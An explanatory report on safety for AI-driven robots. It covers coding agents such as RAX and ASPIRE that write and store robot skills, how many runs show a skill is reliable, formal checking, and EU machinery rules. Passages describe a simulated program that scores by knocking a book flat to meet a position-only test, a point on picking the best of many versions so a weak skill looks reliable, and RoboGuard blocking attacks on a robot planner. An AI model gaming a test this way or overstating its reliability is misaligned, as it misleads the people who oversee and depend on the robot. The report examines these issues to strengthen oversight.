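NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) describes a demonstration at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026. A humanoid fell onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs while several engineers tried to hold it down and appeared to have trouble switching it off. NDTV writes that the remote-control connection had "reportedly" failed, and reproduces a post on X that makes the same claim. Adnkronos' *Robot umanoidi fuori controllo in Cina, i video dei malfunzionamenti* also reports that the remote control had stopped working, and describes a separate accident at the conference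 in which a running robot failed to stop or turn and crashed into a barrier.

These accounts rest on videos and people's comments about them, so the cause is uncertain. A lost connection would explain why the engineers could not stop the robot remotely, but it would not by itself explain the thrashing, since a robot that receives no commands could also lie still. Perhaps the software kept trying to rebalance the robot in a position its designers had not planned for, or kept executing the last command it had received. An electrical fault could also have caused both the thrashing and the loss of control.

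Whatever happened in Beijing, a remotely controlled robot needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact with its operator. In a common design, the operator's equipment sends a signal several times a second. If the signals stop for longer than a set time, software on the robot begins a safe stop without waiting for an instruction. Cutting the power would topple a standing humanoid, but it is probably the best response once the robot is on its back and kicking. To do this, people nearby need a physical switch that works without the radio link and that they can reach without getting close to the limbs.

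1X has fitted the NEO with a computer that can run safety-critical functions on board, so the robot should be able to keep its balance if the household Wi-Fi fails. It is harder to decide what the robot should do about the unfinished chore. An Expert may lose the connection while the robot is holding a knife or standing on the stairs, and each case needs a different response. The robot also cannot finish the chore alone, because the owner booked the Expert for something the robot didn't know how to do.

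## RAX and ASPIRE: coding agents that write and store robot skills

To demonstrate a motion, a person must know how to do the job and have time to show it. A coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and corrects programs, can write the new skill itself. In *Code as Policies* (2023), a language model turned written instructions into short programs that called a robot's existing functions for seeing and moving. The agent in *Voyager* (2023) played the video game Minecraft, saved working programs in a library and reused them.

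By 2026, researchers had combined these ideas on real robots. The same agent can now write a skill, test it and propose it for the library, so it matters more who approves the skill and on what evidence.

### Noticing that a skill is missing

Parakh and colleagues' planner sometimes requested a missing skill only after a person had described what went wrong. *Uni-Skill* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks for missing skills before the robot moves. A vision-language model receives the instruction, a picture of the scene and a description of each basic skill, such as picking up and placing. It judges whether these skills are enough. If they aren't, it describes the missing ones and writes a program that uses both old and new skills. For example, a robot instructed to stir some blocks can already find and grasp the tool, but it needs a new skill for stirring.

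Uni-Skill also has to find a motion for the new skill. Xie and colleagues used software to cut 350 hours of robot video into more than 10,000 labelled clips and sort them by verb. Uni-Skill retrieves clips of a similar action, and OpenAI's GPT-4o uses them as examples to mark out a path for the gripper.

On ten simulated tasks that the basic skills did not cover, Uni-Skill succeeded 41% of the time. MOKA, an earlier method in which a model also marks points on a picture, succeeded 10% of the time. On a real arm, Uni-Skill averaged 73% and MOKA 39% over eight tasks, with ten trials of each. When Xie and colleagues switched off the step that adds new skills, Uni-Skill failed at most of the simulated tasks.

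Uni-Skill has no admission step, so the robot first tries a new skill while doing the job. At a success rate of 41%, many of these first attempts will fail.

### How RAX turns a success into a program

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, present RAX, a system that tries out its skills on the robot before storing them. On real robots, its coding agent is Anthropic's Claude Code. The agent receives an instruction, access to the robot's cameras and controls, and documents explaining how they work. Nobody demonstrates the motion, and the language model itself does not change. The agent works in four steps:

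1. It controls the robot directly, one command at a time, until it has completed the task.
2. It writes a program that does the same job but measures the positions of the objects afresh in every scene. Each stage of the program checks its preconditions, makes a motion and checks the result.
3. It runs the program in new layouts, steps in when the program fails and corrects the code.
4. Once the program has worked without help, the agent submits it to the skill library with its preconditions and a record of the successful run.

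In one test, a Franka arm had to open the drawer of an air fryer, put a banana in the basket and close the drawer. Gripping the handle from the front, as a person would, left the arm almost no room to pull, so the agent had it grip a short horizontal part of the handle from above and pull the drawer out three centimetres at a time. The banana was 18 centimetres long and the basket only 19 centimetres across. When the arm let go with its hand level, the banana touched the top of the fryer, so the agent tilted the hand by 60 degrees.

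The agent then wrote about 1,500 lines of Python. The program finds the fryer by fitting a circle to its dark lid, and rejects the measurement unless the radius is between 4.5 and 8 centimetres. After pulling the drawer, it measures how far the handle has moved, and counts the step as a failure if the drawer is more than three centimetres short of where it should be.

The agent's first success took 72 minutes of computation and about three minutes of robot time. An unattended run of the finished program took 18 seconds of computation and two and a half minutes of robot time. The arm was hardly faster, but the model no longer had to work out each movement. The 72 minutes also include the agent's exploration of an unfamiliar task, so experience alone would have saved some of that time.

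The program ran nine times on the robot. Four runs were clean, unattended successes, one ended in a collision, and at least three needed help to finish. Another passage in the paper gives timings for what seem to be five unattended successes. After some of the successes, the agent asked the operator to move or turn the fryer so it could test the program in new positions. The fryer moved by up to seven centimetres and its handle turned by up to 18 degrees.

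### The "Unsure" exception

A finished program cannot reason about an unfamiliar scene as the agent can, so the agent writes in points at which the program should stop. If the program cannot locate an object or plan a motion, it raises an exception called "Unsure", which interrupts the program and returns control to the agent. The agent can then examine the scene, complete the step itself, correct the code or ask the operator for help.

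Huang and colleagues tested this with a shell game. An operator hid a small cube under one of four cups and shuffled the cups, and the arm had to find the cube. The program could track the cube when the operator lowered a cup over it. In the ninth trial, the operator instead dropped the cube into an upright cup and turned the cup over. The program detected no hiding event and stopped without moving the arm. The agent wrote a detector for this move, tested it on recordings of earlier trials and resumed the game about a minute later. The arm lifted the correct cup and picked up the cube.

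A program can raise an exception only for a problem that the agent wrote a check for. In the third trial, the operator had moved the cube during the game, but the program was written for a cube that stayed in one place, so it chose a decoy cup. In a simulated kitchen task, a cabinet stood on the opposite side of the table from where the program was written to find it, and the program failed in all 50 layouts. In 38 of them, it found no drawer in the expected place and stopped at the first step. In the other 12, it passed this check but still failed. The agent then added 36 lines of code that mirrored the program's movements, and the program succeeded in all 50.

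*ReSkill* reports a less encouraging figure for a program that stores tools. Of the 26 simulated runs that failed in the later stages of the program's development, 24 had passed all its own checks.

One reason may be that the same camera often guides both the motion and the check, so an error in the image can make both wrong. *META-ROBOT* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from other sensors. When the robot picks up a thin towel, a change in its joint torque indicates contact, then gripper feedback and a trial lift confirm the grasp. The robot can also tell an empty bottle from an identical-looking full one by weight.

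### Commands the robot refuses

The agent in RAX works in an isolated part of the computer and reaches the robot only through a fixed set of tools. Behind these tools is a layer of software that the agent cannot change. It runs the motors and cameras and enforces several safeguards:

- The robot moves only while an operator has armed it, and disarming it stops it immediately.
- Before each motion, the software checks the command against the limits of the workspace and the joints, and checks that the robot will not hit itself. On a mobile robot, it also checks the load on the joints.
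- If a command would break a limit, the software refuses it before the robot moves and reports which limit was the problem, so that the agent can try something else.

Finished programs use the same tools as the agent, so these limits also apply when a program runs without the agent. This makes the limits more dependable than a written instruction to be careful, which a language model might not follow. But this is research software, and a factory would also need certified safety functions.

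Refusing a command can stall the task. In one air-fryer run, the software refused some long movements, and the program could not continue until the agent intervened. An agent that can see which limit it has hit may also learn to plan up to that limit, which is safe only if the engineers have left a margin.

### A cabinet and a camera

Commands that passed these checks still caused two collisions. In one, the agent told the RB-Y1, a wheeled robot with a torso and two arms, to turn on the spot, and the back of its base swung into a cabinet. The turn was within the robot's limits and did not make it hit itself, but the safeguards did not include a map of the furniture.

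The other collision happened during the first run of the air-fryer program, when the Franka arm moved into an unusual posture and its elbow hit a camera beside the table. For this arm, the software checked the workspace, the joints and the table, but not the cameras. RAX's previews would not have revealed either problem because they show the robot without its surroundings.

The agent adopted a new rule after each collision, and another after a wrist overloaded:

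| What happened | Rule for later programs |
|---|---|
| The base hit a cabinet while turning | Check every base movement against the whole area the base will sweep |
| The elbow hit a camera | Use only natural arm postures and keep the arm away from the cameras |
| A wrist overloaded as the robot lifted a bucket from a squat | Stand up before lifting |

The operator suggested the last rule, and the agent worked out the others. It also recalibrated one camera and stopped using another that had moved too far. Later, it declined to pick up a banana because the arm would have passed within about a centimetre of a camera, and asked the operator to move the banana.

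These rules are stored only in the agent's notes and programs. The protected software still permits the same turn and posture, so a later program could repeat the collision if the agent overlooked the rule. Engineers could add the cabinet and the cameras to the protected software as forbidden regions, which no program could ignore. This would work for fixed objects, but a chair or a person would need continuous tracking.

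The agent also learned each rule only after something had gone wrong. This is acceptable in a laboratory when the obstacle is a cabinet, but not when it is a person. By contrast, the commands Claude wrote for the Mars rover were run through a digital twin and reviewed by engineers before the rover moved.

### Storing and reusing skills

RAX keeps a separate skill library for each real robot. Each session works on its own copy, and a new skill joins the main library only after a check of its structure, starting point and evidence of unattended success. One such success appears to be enough. Huang and colleagues are clearer about this evidence than about who or what makes the final decision.

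The RB-Y1 tidied a corner of a laboratory using skills the agent had stored in earlier sessions for moving a chair, stacking cups, lifting a basket and carrying a box. The agent combined these with some new code and completed all six parts of the job in each of three attempts. The third attempt took 98 minutes. The agent supervised throughout, and an operator gave advice and reset the scene between attempts. The attempts therefore show that the skills were useful, but not that the robot could tidy up alone.

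The agent also changed the skills as it used them. After two failed grasps, for instance, it changed the chair skill to make the gripper reach four centimetres deeper. Such a change may improve the skill, but the evidence in the library came from the old version.

ReSkill has a stricter rule for changes. It tests each revised program against the current one on the same simulated layouts, and the agent that wrote the revision never sees the records of these tests. If the two versions differ by no more than four successes in 64 runs, both run at least twice more on the layouts where their results differed. This testing seems justified, because only 150 of the 317 revisions that could be compared this way raised the success rate.

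ReSkill's final programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials of eight tasks, and in 62 of 80 trials of the same tasks on a real robot. Of the 18 failures on the real robot, six began with a perception error, eight with a slip or lost contact, and four with a switch to the next stage that came too early or too late.

### ASPIRE: another agent has to repeat the success

In RAX, the evidence that a skill works comes from the agent that wrote it. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires a different agent to reproduce the success. The paper was published in July and later revised to include newer models.

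A skill in ASPIRE is usually more like an engineer's note than a complete routine. It describes a type of failure, how to repair it and when the advice applies, sometimes with sample code. In one simulated household task, a robot found a radio on a table but could not drive up to it. The record of each function call showed that the robot had located the radio correctly, but the route planner kept failing because the destination was within about 20 centimetres of the table's edge, where the collision-avoidance software blocked the robot from going. The agent repaired the program by trying other directions of approach, and the library now contains that advice for any robot that gets stuck near an obstacle in the same way.

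ASPIRE admits a skill as follows:

1. The agent that made the repair reports what failed, what fixed it and which part might be useful elsewhere.
2. A new agent, which did not work on the repair, receives the proposed skill and attempts the same task in some of the test layouts. It marks each part of the skill as sound, defective or untested.
3. A coordinating agent checks that the program has used only the functions it is allowed to use. It then stores the parts that are reusable and whose success the new agent reproduced.

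The check on functions stops a program from reading an object's exact position from the simulator instead of finding it with the camera. A program that did this would pass every simulated test but would not work on a real robot.

Having a new agent repeat the task can reveal that a repair worked only by luck, or that the note leaves out a step the first agent assumed. It is less likely to reveal a mistake both agents share, which is a real possibility if the same language model drives both. The new agent also attempts only the task that produced the skill, so its success is weak evidence of whether the advice will help or mislead on other tasks.

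The check happens only once. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that stored skills may become outdated, redundant or misleading as the library grows, and that this can harm performance on individual tasks. They suggest retesting old skills and removing bad ones.

On balance, the library helped in the researchers' tests. After it was complete, they used Claude Opus 5 to retry five simulated tasks that had scored low. Scores improved on four of them. The task of putting a bottle in a drawer and closing it rose from 0 successes in 50 layouts to 36. The agents also did more debugging during these second attempts, so the stored skills may not account for all of the improvement.

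### Simulation results by model

Lu and colleagues tested ASPIRE with 12 language models. The following results are for ten tasks from LIBERO-Pro, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, after the benchmark's designers had rearranged the objects. Each agent started with an empty library.

| Model | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% |
| Kimi K3 | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91% |
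| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.2% |

Kimi K3 was the best model whose weights anyone can download. Computing cost about $12 per task with Sonnet 5.5, about $18 with Opus 5.5 and about $60 with Opus 5, even though Opus 5 was less successful. With Opus 5.5, ASPIRE averaged 99% success over all 80 LIBERO-Pro tasks.

The rest of the system matters more when the model is weaker. With Opus 4.6, detailed records of each function call raised average success from 14% to 62%, and a search through several alternative programs raised it to 72%. With the strongest models, the same search added at most two percentage points to average success on three groups of tasks, although it still solved some difficult tasks that had otherwise failed.

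Huang and colleagues report that RAX scored 84.4% on rearranged LIBERO-Pro tasks and ASPIRE scored 63.2%. But RAX used Opus 5.5 and ASPIRE used Opus 4.6, and ASPIRE's later results with Opus 5.5 are higher than RAX's. ASPIRE's agents also usually debugged their programs on rearranged layouts, whereas RAX developed its programs on the original layouts and adapted only five of the 40 to the new arrangement. RAX's score is therefore better evidence of how well a program works after a change it wasn't prepared for. Without any adaptation, RAX's programs succeeded 76% of the time.

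A program can also score well in simulation by using a method that nobody would accept at home. One task was to put a book under a shelf that was too low for a hand holding the book upright. Opus 5.5 wrote a program that knocked the book flat without grasping it and pushed it into place, which worked in 68% of layouts. Opus 4.6 never succeeded. The simulator scores only the book's final position, so a program that would have knocked over a glass on the way still counts as a success. To exclude such methods, test designers have to specify what the robot must avoid as well as what it must achieve.

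### Results on real robots

Lu and colleagues used GPT-5.5 for their tests on a real two-armed robot. The agent wrote programs for three tasks, with and without a related skill that ASPIRE had discovered on a different robot in simulation. The number of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, roughly measures how much work the agent needed.

| Task | Success without the skill | Success with the skill | Tokens without the skill | Tokens with the skill |
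|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 8.7 million | 5.1 million |
| Lift a drinks can | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 61.9 million | 6.6 million |
| Open and push a drawer | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 334.9 million | 81.7 million |

The stored skills saved work on all three tasks, but the drawer program still failed almost half the time. Each success rate also appears to come from testing a single program. Twenty trials can measure how well that program works, but the agent might have written a better or worse one on another attempt, with or without the skill.

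In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra used the same robot to solve a Rubik's Cube. The first attempt was still unfinished after 51 minutes. The next two succeeded in 39 and 77 minutes. The third attempt needed far more turns, but averaged three minutes per turn, down from 17 in the first. A person scrambled the cube, gave initial guidance and reset the scene between attempts.

RAX's tests on real robots are harder to summarise as a success rate because the agent kept changing its programs and the operator sometimes helped. In one test, the agent fitted metal pegs into holes with 0.1 millimetres to spare, but it controlled the arm under supervision and never ran an unattended program for the task.

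### What a run of successes proves

A skill that has worked five times out of five may seem ready for the library. Suppose that every run has the same chance p of failing, and that one run does not affect another. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find out how bad the skill could still be, engineers can look for the failure rate at which such a perfect record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

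(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value of p is called the 95% upper bound. For five successes, it is 1 − 0.549, or about 45%. A skill that fails nearly half the time could therefore still produce five successes by luck. The bound falls slowly as the number of successes grows:

| Successes without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
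| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

The single unattended success that RAX seems to require is therefore weak evidence that a skill is reliable. Even the perfect score for putting a bowl on a plate is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. For the drinks can, which had one failure in 20, the failure rate could be as high as about 22%.

To bring the bound down to 1%, the robot needs 299 runs without a failure. If it fails once, it needs 473 runs in total. RAX's last air-fryer run took 210 seconds, so 299 such runs would take more than 17 hours, plus the time someone would need to take the banana out and rearrange the scene between runs.

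The calculation also assumes that nobody changes the program between runs. The agent corrected two errors in the air-fryer program after its eighth run on the task, so its four clean successes came from at least two versions. The trials must also resemble the situations where people will use the skill. Three hundred successes with the fryer in one place would be weak evidence that the skill works when the fryer is somewhere else.

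Choosing the best of many programs by their test results can also make the chosen program look more reliable than it is. Suppose an agent writes 20 versions of a skill, each of which works only half the time, and tests each version five times. Any one version has a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five tests, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 47%. The agent could then present that version with five successes in five tests, even though it works only half the time.

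The remedy is to choose a version first and then test it on new layouts. Lu and colleagues do this in simulation, running each final program on layouts not used to develop it. The ReSkill paper acknowledges that its average of 83.6% on ten simulated tasks includes some of the runs used to choose the programs.

Simulation makes it practical to run hundreds of trials, but the bound then applies to the simulator rather than the real robot. ReSkill dropped from 90% in simulation to 77.5% on the real robot, even though the researchers built the simulation to match the real scenes.

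### Checking every possible sequence

Some failures are so serious that even a rate of 1% is far too high. For a rule such as "never move the arm while a person is in the zone", engineers can use formal checking, which examines every sequence of events that a model of the robot and its surroundings allows. They write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

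G (person in zone → arm not moving)

G means "at every moment", and the arrow means "if the first statement is true, so is the second".

A program called a model checker then explores all the states that the model can reach from its starting point. If one of them breaks the rule, the checker reports the sequence of events that led there. Suppose a robot program checks the zone once and then moves the arm for three seconds. The checker might report this sequence:

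1. The zone is empty and the arm is still.
2. The program checks the zone and finds nobody.
3. The arm starts to move.
4. A person walks into the zone while the arm is moving.

A hundred ordinary trials could miss this problem if nobody happened to walk in during those three seconds. Even with continuous checks of the zone, the model checker would still find a violation, because a moving arm needs time to stop. The engineers would have to rewrite the rule so that the arm must stop within, for example, half a second of a person's arrival. They would also have to place the edge of the zone far enough away, since someone walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 80 centimetres in that time.

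Temporal logic can also describe the order of events, for example that a robot must put down a knife before it approaches a person. Limits that apply to one command at a time, like RAX's, cannot express such a rule, because picking up a knife and approaching a person may each be acceptable alone.

*SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) applies such rules to plans that language models write. It has a model translate an instruction into temporal logic several times, groups equivalent formulas and chooses a formula from the largest group. It then prevents the planner from producing a plan that breaks that formula. Compared with earlier planners, SELP increased the share of tasks completed without breaking the instructions by 10.8% for simulated drones and 20.4% for robot arms. Choosing the largest group reduces translation errors, but if most of the translations contain the same mistake, the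 software will enforce the wrong rule.

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe a system called RoboGuard in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*. It uses a language model to turn general safety rules into temporal logic that fits the robot's current surroundings, and then changes any plan that conflicts with the rules. When the researchers attacked the robot's planner with instructions designed to make it cause harm, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%.

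A runtime monitor can check the same kind of rule while the robot works and stop the arm as soon as the rule is about to be broken. The monitor does not need a complete model of the program, which helps with code such as RAX's 1,500 lines of Python. But it checks only the sequence of actions the robot is carrying out, so it may detect a problem when no safe action is left. A task graph with a few clearly defined stages, like those in ReSkill, is easier to check in advance.

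### A proof cannot see the person

In the formula, "person in zone" is a value that software sets to true or false. The proof shows that the arm stops whenever that value is true. If a cabinet hides a person from the camera, the value stays false, and the arm can move beside them without violating the formula.

The proof therefore has to be combined with evidence from trials, the only way to measure how often the robot fails to detect people. By the earlier calculation, engineers would need 299 independent appearances without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than one person in 100. These would have to include people who are crouching, partly hidden or badly lit, in roughly the proportions the robot will meet.

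Engineers can make the rule more cautious by requiring the arm to stop unless the sensors confirm that the zone is empty. A blocked or disconnected camera would then stop the arm. The stricter rule would not help if the software misclassifies a crouching person as a box, because the software would still report an empty zone.

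## A factory robot under the 2025 ISO standard and the EU Machinery Regulation

RAX stored a skill after what seems to have been a single unattended success. In a European factory, a new routine also has to be safe for the people around the robot, and the law makes a particular company responsible for that. The two main texts are ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, which the standards body ISO revised in 2025, and the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). The regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027 and covers most machines, but not motor vehicles such as robotaxis.

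For example, a factory installs a palletising robot in February 2027. Its arm stacks boxes on pallets inside a fence. Full pallets leave through an opening with a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the arm if a person crosses it. When a box falls, the arm stops and a worker opens the gate in the fence, goes in and picks up the box.

A few months later, the factory wants a routine called "retrieve fallen box". Version A picks up boxes that have landed inside the fence. It uses the same suction gripper and stays within the speed, reach and load that the original risk assessment covered. Version B also fetches boxes that have slid through the opening into an aisle where people walk.

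### Manufacturer, integrator and user

ISO 10218 has two parts. Part 1 is for the company that makes the robot arm. ISO (2025) describes the robot in this part as an incomplete machine, because an arm can't do a job until someone fits a gripper and installs it in a workplace. Part 2 is for the integrator, which combines the arm with the gripper, conveyor and fence into a working cell for the user, the factory.

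The Regulation places the main duties on the "manufacturer" of the finished machine. This is usually the integrator, since it sells the cell under its own name, but a factory that builds a cell for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. The manufacturer assesses the risks, compiles the technical documents and carries out a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a machine meets the legal requirements. It then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark.

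The ISO standard is voluntary, but once the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that a machine built to that standard meets the requirements the standard covers. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, the Commission listed the 2025 version of ISO 10218 on 7 September 2026, but under the old directive. The Regulation needs its own list, and draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, described the first one as a priority in April. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) warns manufacturers not to wait for that list, because they must assess risks in any case, using current technical standards and the state of the science.

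### Safety functions and performance levels

A risk assessment starts with the limits of the machine, including foreseeable misuse. The integrator lists the hazards, estimates how severe and how likely each injury would be, and decides which risks to reduce. Under the Regulation, the integrator should first remove a hazard by design if possible, then add protection such as a fence, and only then rely on warnings and training.

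Some of this protection depends on the control system. Stopping the arm when the gate opens is a safety function, meaning that a person is at greater risk if it fails. Each safety function must meet a required level of reliability, called a performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). At level d, the average chance of a dangerous failure is less than one in a million per hour. A robot's safety functions commonly must also meet "category 3", which means that no single fault may disable the function. Engineers usually achieve this with two separate channels, either of which can stop the arm.

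The previous standard generally required level d and category 3 for safety-related control functions. IBF Solutions reports that the 2025 version largely drops this rule and lists a level for each function. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the robot-control maker KEBA, still gives level d with category 3 as the minimum, but with alternatives. The two accounts may describe different parts of the standard. IDEC, which makes industrial switches and controls, lists the performance requirements in Part 1 as binding, whereas IBF Solutions describes the list in Part 2 as informative.

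One of KEBA's alternatives is a probability of dangerous failure below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one failure in about 258 years of continuous operation. At that limit, a given safety function would fail about once every three months across 1,000 robots. Such a failure injures someone only if a person needs the protection before anyone notices the fault. The figure covers only failures of the safety system itself, not a neural network's mistakes in detecting people.

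Manufacturers have had to do extra work to meet the new standard. In Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, a representative of the robot maker Teradyne counted more than 20 required safety functions, compared with only a few in the 2011 version, and expected every manufacturer to have gaps to fill. KEBA's Markus Winter welcomed the longer list because it makes clear which functions are mandatory. According to Mitsubishi Electric, Part 2 classes safety functions as required, optional or conditional. For example, an emergency stop is required, while slowing the arm near people is optional and depends on the application.

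### Two kinds of stop

A protective stop happens automatically, for instance when someone opens the gate. The robot keeps its place in the program, so it can continue once the gate is closed and a person has reset the system. A person who sees danger triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button. The Regulation requires the stop command to remain in force until somebody deliberately releases it, and releasing it must not restart the machine. The emergency stop is a backup and cannot replace the fence or the light curtain.

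Both differ from a program that pauses to ask for help. If "retrieve fallen box" cannot find the box, the program can hold the arm still and call a worker. But a bug or a late answer from a remote colleague could restart the arm while the worker is reaching under it. The gate switch protects the worker by triggering a protective stop that the program cannot override.

### Version A: inside the original limits

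According to IDEC, the 2025 standard counts the task program as part of the robot application, along with the robot, the boxes and the supporting equipment. Version A therefore changes the application that the integrator assessed, even though every bolt stays where it was. A sensible approval would go like this:

1. An engineer compares the routine with the original risk assessment. The floor must lie within the arm's permitted space, and a torn box must not throw its contents over the fence.
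2. The engineer tries the routine inside the cell at reduced speed.
3. With the gate closed and nobody inside, the robot runs the routine at full speed on boxes in different positions, including damaged ones.
4. The engineer confirms that the safety settings have not changed, then opens the gate and breaks the light curtain during the new routine to check that the arm stops in time.
5. The factory records the version, the test results and the name of the person who approved it.

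Reduced-speed testing is risky because the engineer is inside the fence. The Regulation requires a mode selector that disables all other modes and lets the arm move only while someone holds a control. Robot standards have long limited the speed in this mode to 250 millimetres a second. The usual handheld control has a switch that the engineer must hold in its middle position, and the arm stops if they let go or clench their hand in fright.

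A slow test shows whether the arm goes to the right place. The third step checks whether a half-open box will swing off the suction cups at two metres a second, which a slow test can't show. The fourth step is needed even when nobody has changed the safety functions, because an arm takes longer to stop when it is stretched out and carrying a load. If the integrator measured the stopping distance only in the middle of the cell, an arm stretched out low near the opening could travel further than that before it stops.

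If the checks succeed, the factory itself can approve version A. The machine must keep evidence of the software change, and Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* points out that this requirement applies to authorised changes as well as tampering.

### Version B: the factory becomes the manufacturer

The Regulation treats a change to a machine as a "substantial modification" if it is made after the machine has gone on the market or entered service, the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

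Version B meets the first three conditions because the arm could now hit someone in the aisle. It meets the last because of how the factory deals with that danger. Pallets have to leave through the opening and people need the aisle, so the factory chooses a laser scanner that slows or stops the arm when somebody approaches. Connecting the scanner alters the safety control system, which makes the modification substantial. If the factory could instead move a fixed fence outwards to enclose the spot where boxes land, it would add a guard without altering the safety controls, and on a literal reading the modification would not be substantial.

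The scanner has to detect a person early enough for the arm to stop. A standard way to calculate the distance is

S = v(r + s) + ur + d + C

where v is the person's walking speed, r is the time the system takes to react, s is the time the arm takes to stop, u is the arm's speed, d is how far it travels while braking, and C is an allowance for an outstretched arm and measurement errors. Walking speed is usually taken as 1.6 metres a second. With assumed figures for the arm, the results are:

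| Arm speed | Reaction time | Stopping time | Braking distance | Required distance, without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.2 s | 0.5 s | 0.25 m | 1.57 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.2 s | 0.1 s | 0.01 m | 0.54 m |

If the aisle is too narrow for the larger distance, the arm must move slowly whenever it is outside the fence. Because that speed limit then protects people, it has to be a safety function with a performance level, and a speed command in the routine is not enough.

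Whoever carries out a substantial modification counts as the manufacturer. If the factory's own engineers do the work, the factory must produce the risk assessment, documents and declaration, and attach the CE mark. If the palletiser is one machine in a production line and the change doesn't affect the safety of the other machines, these duties apply only to the palletiser.

The factory then has to validate the new protection. Its engineers would approach the scanner from several directions, measure how quickly the arm stops, and disconnect the scanner to check that this also stops the arm. They would repeat the tests with the arm at its longest reach and carrying its heaviest box.

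| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Where the arm goes | Inside the fence | Into the aisle |
| New hazard | None, if the checks succeed | Arm or box may hit a passer-by |
| Change to the safety controls | None | Scanner and speed limit |
| Substantial modification | No | Yes |
| Who approves it | Factory, as user | Factory, as manufacturer |
| Outside assessment | No | No, with an ordinary scanner |

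The last row follows from the Regulation's list of high-risk machines. A palletising robot isn't on the list, so its manufacturer assesses it without an outside body. The scanner is on the list as a device for detecting people, but its own manufacturer will already have handled that assessment. So although version B involves much more work than version A, the factory still approves its own change.

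The line between the two is not always this clear. An expert interviewed by item, a maker of factory equipment, says there is no official guidance yet on judging changes under the Regulation. The expert recommends using a German labour ministry paper written for the old directive. IBF Solutions reported that the Commission planned to publish its guide in the last quarter of 2026, but that only draft chapters dated October were available.

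### When the protection itself learns

The factory might prefer a camera and a neural network to the scanner, because a network could tell a person from a box and stop the arm less often. The Regulation has a stricter procedure for safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", which must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a national government. If the learned system is built into a machine, the body assesses only that system, not the rest of the cell.

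The manufacturer can choose among three procedures. In the first, the notified body examines a sample of the design, and the manufacturer then ensures that each unit matches it. In the second, the notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's whole quality system. In the third, the notified body examines the individual machine, which would probably suit a factory with a single modified cell.

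The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear. A network that keeps learning in the aisle clearly evolves, while one that engineers train once and then freeze does not in the ordinary sense of the word. A network that engineers retrain every month on pictures from the aisle lies between these cases. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) reads the rule broadly and advises that any machine using machine learning for a safety function needs a notified body. The legal text is narrower, but a factory that relies on the narrow reading risks disagreement from the authorities.

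The Regulation also limits what a self-evolving control system may do after approval:

- It must not cause actions outside the machine's "defined task and movement space".
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if this could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase.
- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.
- Software that performs a safety function must be able to record data on its safety decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. The log of safety-software versions must be kept for five.

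The risk assessment must cover hazards from any change in the robot's behaviour that the manufacturer intends and can foresee. In practice, this favours fixed limits on the learned part's motions, like those in RAX's protected software but with a proven performance level.

### Human oversight after the Omnibus

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can understand their abilities and limits, watch for problems and interpret their output correctly. These people must also be able to ignore or reverse the output and bring the system to a safe stop. The design must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

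Automation bias is a realistic danger when a language model writes routines. An engineer who has approved 40 good routines may barely look at the next one. A screen with only an "approve" button would make this worse. A better screen would show what has changed since the last version and how close the arm comes to each limit. The factory could also occasionally insert a faulty routine to check that reviewers catch it.

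Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply directly to the palletising robot. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a law that moved machinery to a list of products governed by their own safety laws. The Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These should include human oversight, because the Omnibus refers to the whole part of the AI Act that contains Article 14. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body concerned with workplace risks, notes that the effect of the requirements will depend on how the Commission words them.

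Even then, the requirements will cover only high-risk AI, such as a learned system that protects people. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that AI used only for purposes such as automation or convenience does not count as a safety component, unless its failure could endanger someone. A model that writes version A would probably fall outside the requirements, because the fence and the gate switch protect people even if the routine is wrong. If only the model's own code kept the arm away from passers-by, the requirements could apply.

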